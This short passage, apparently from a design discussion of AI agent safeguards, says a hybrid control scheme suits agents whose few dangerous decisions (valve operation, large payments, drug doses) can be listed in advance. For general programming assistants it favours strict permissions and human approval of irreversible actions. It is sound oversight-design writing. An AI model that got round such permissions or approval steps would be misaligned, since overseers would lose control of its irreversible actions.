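The hybrid is most useful when a few decisions are dangerous and someone can list when they should be made, such as operating a valve, making a payment above a certain size or setting a drug dose. It is much less suitable for a general programming assistant, because users want the assistant to take steps that nobody planned. For that kind of agent, strict permissions and human approval of irreversible actions are easier to check than the agent's reasons.
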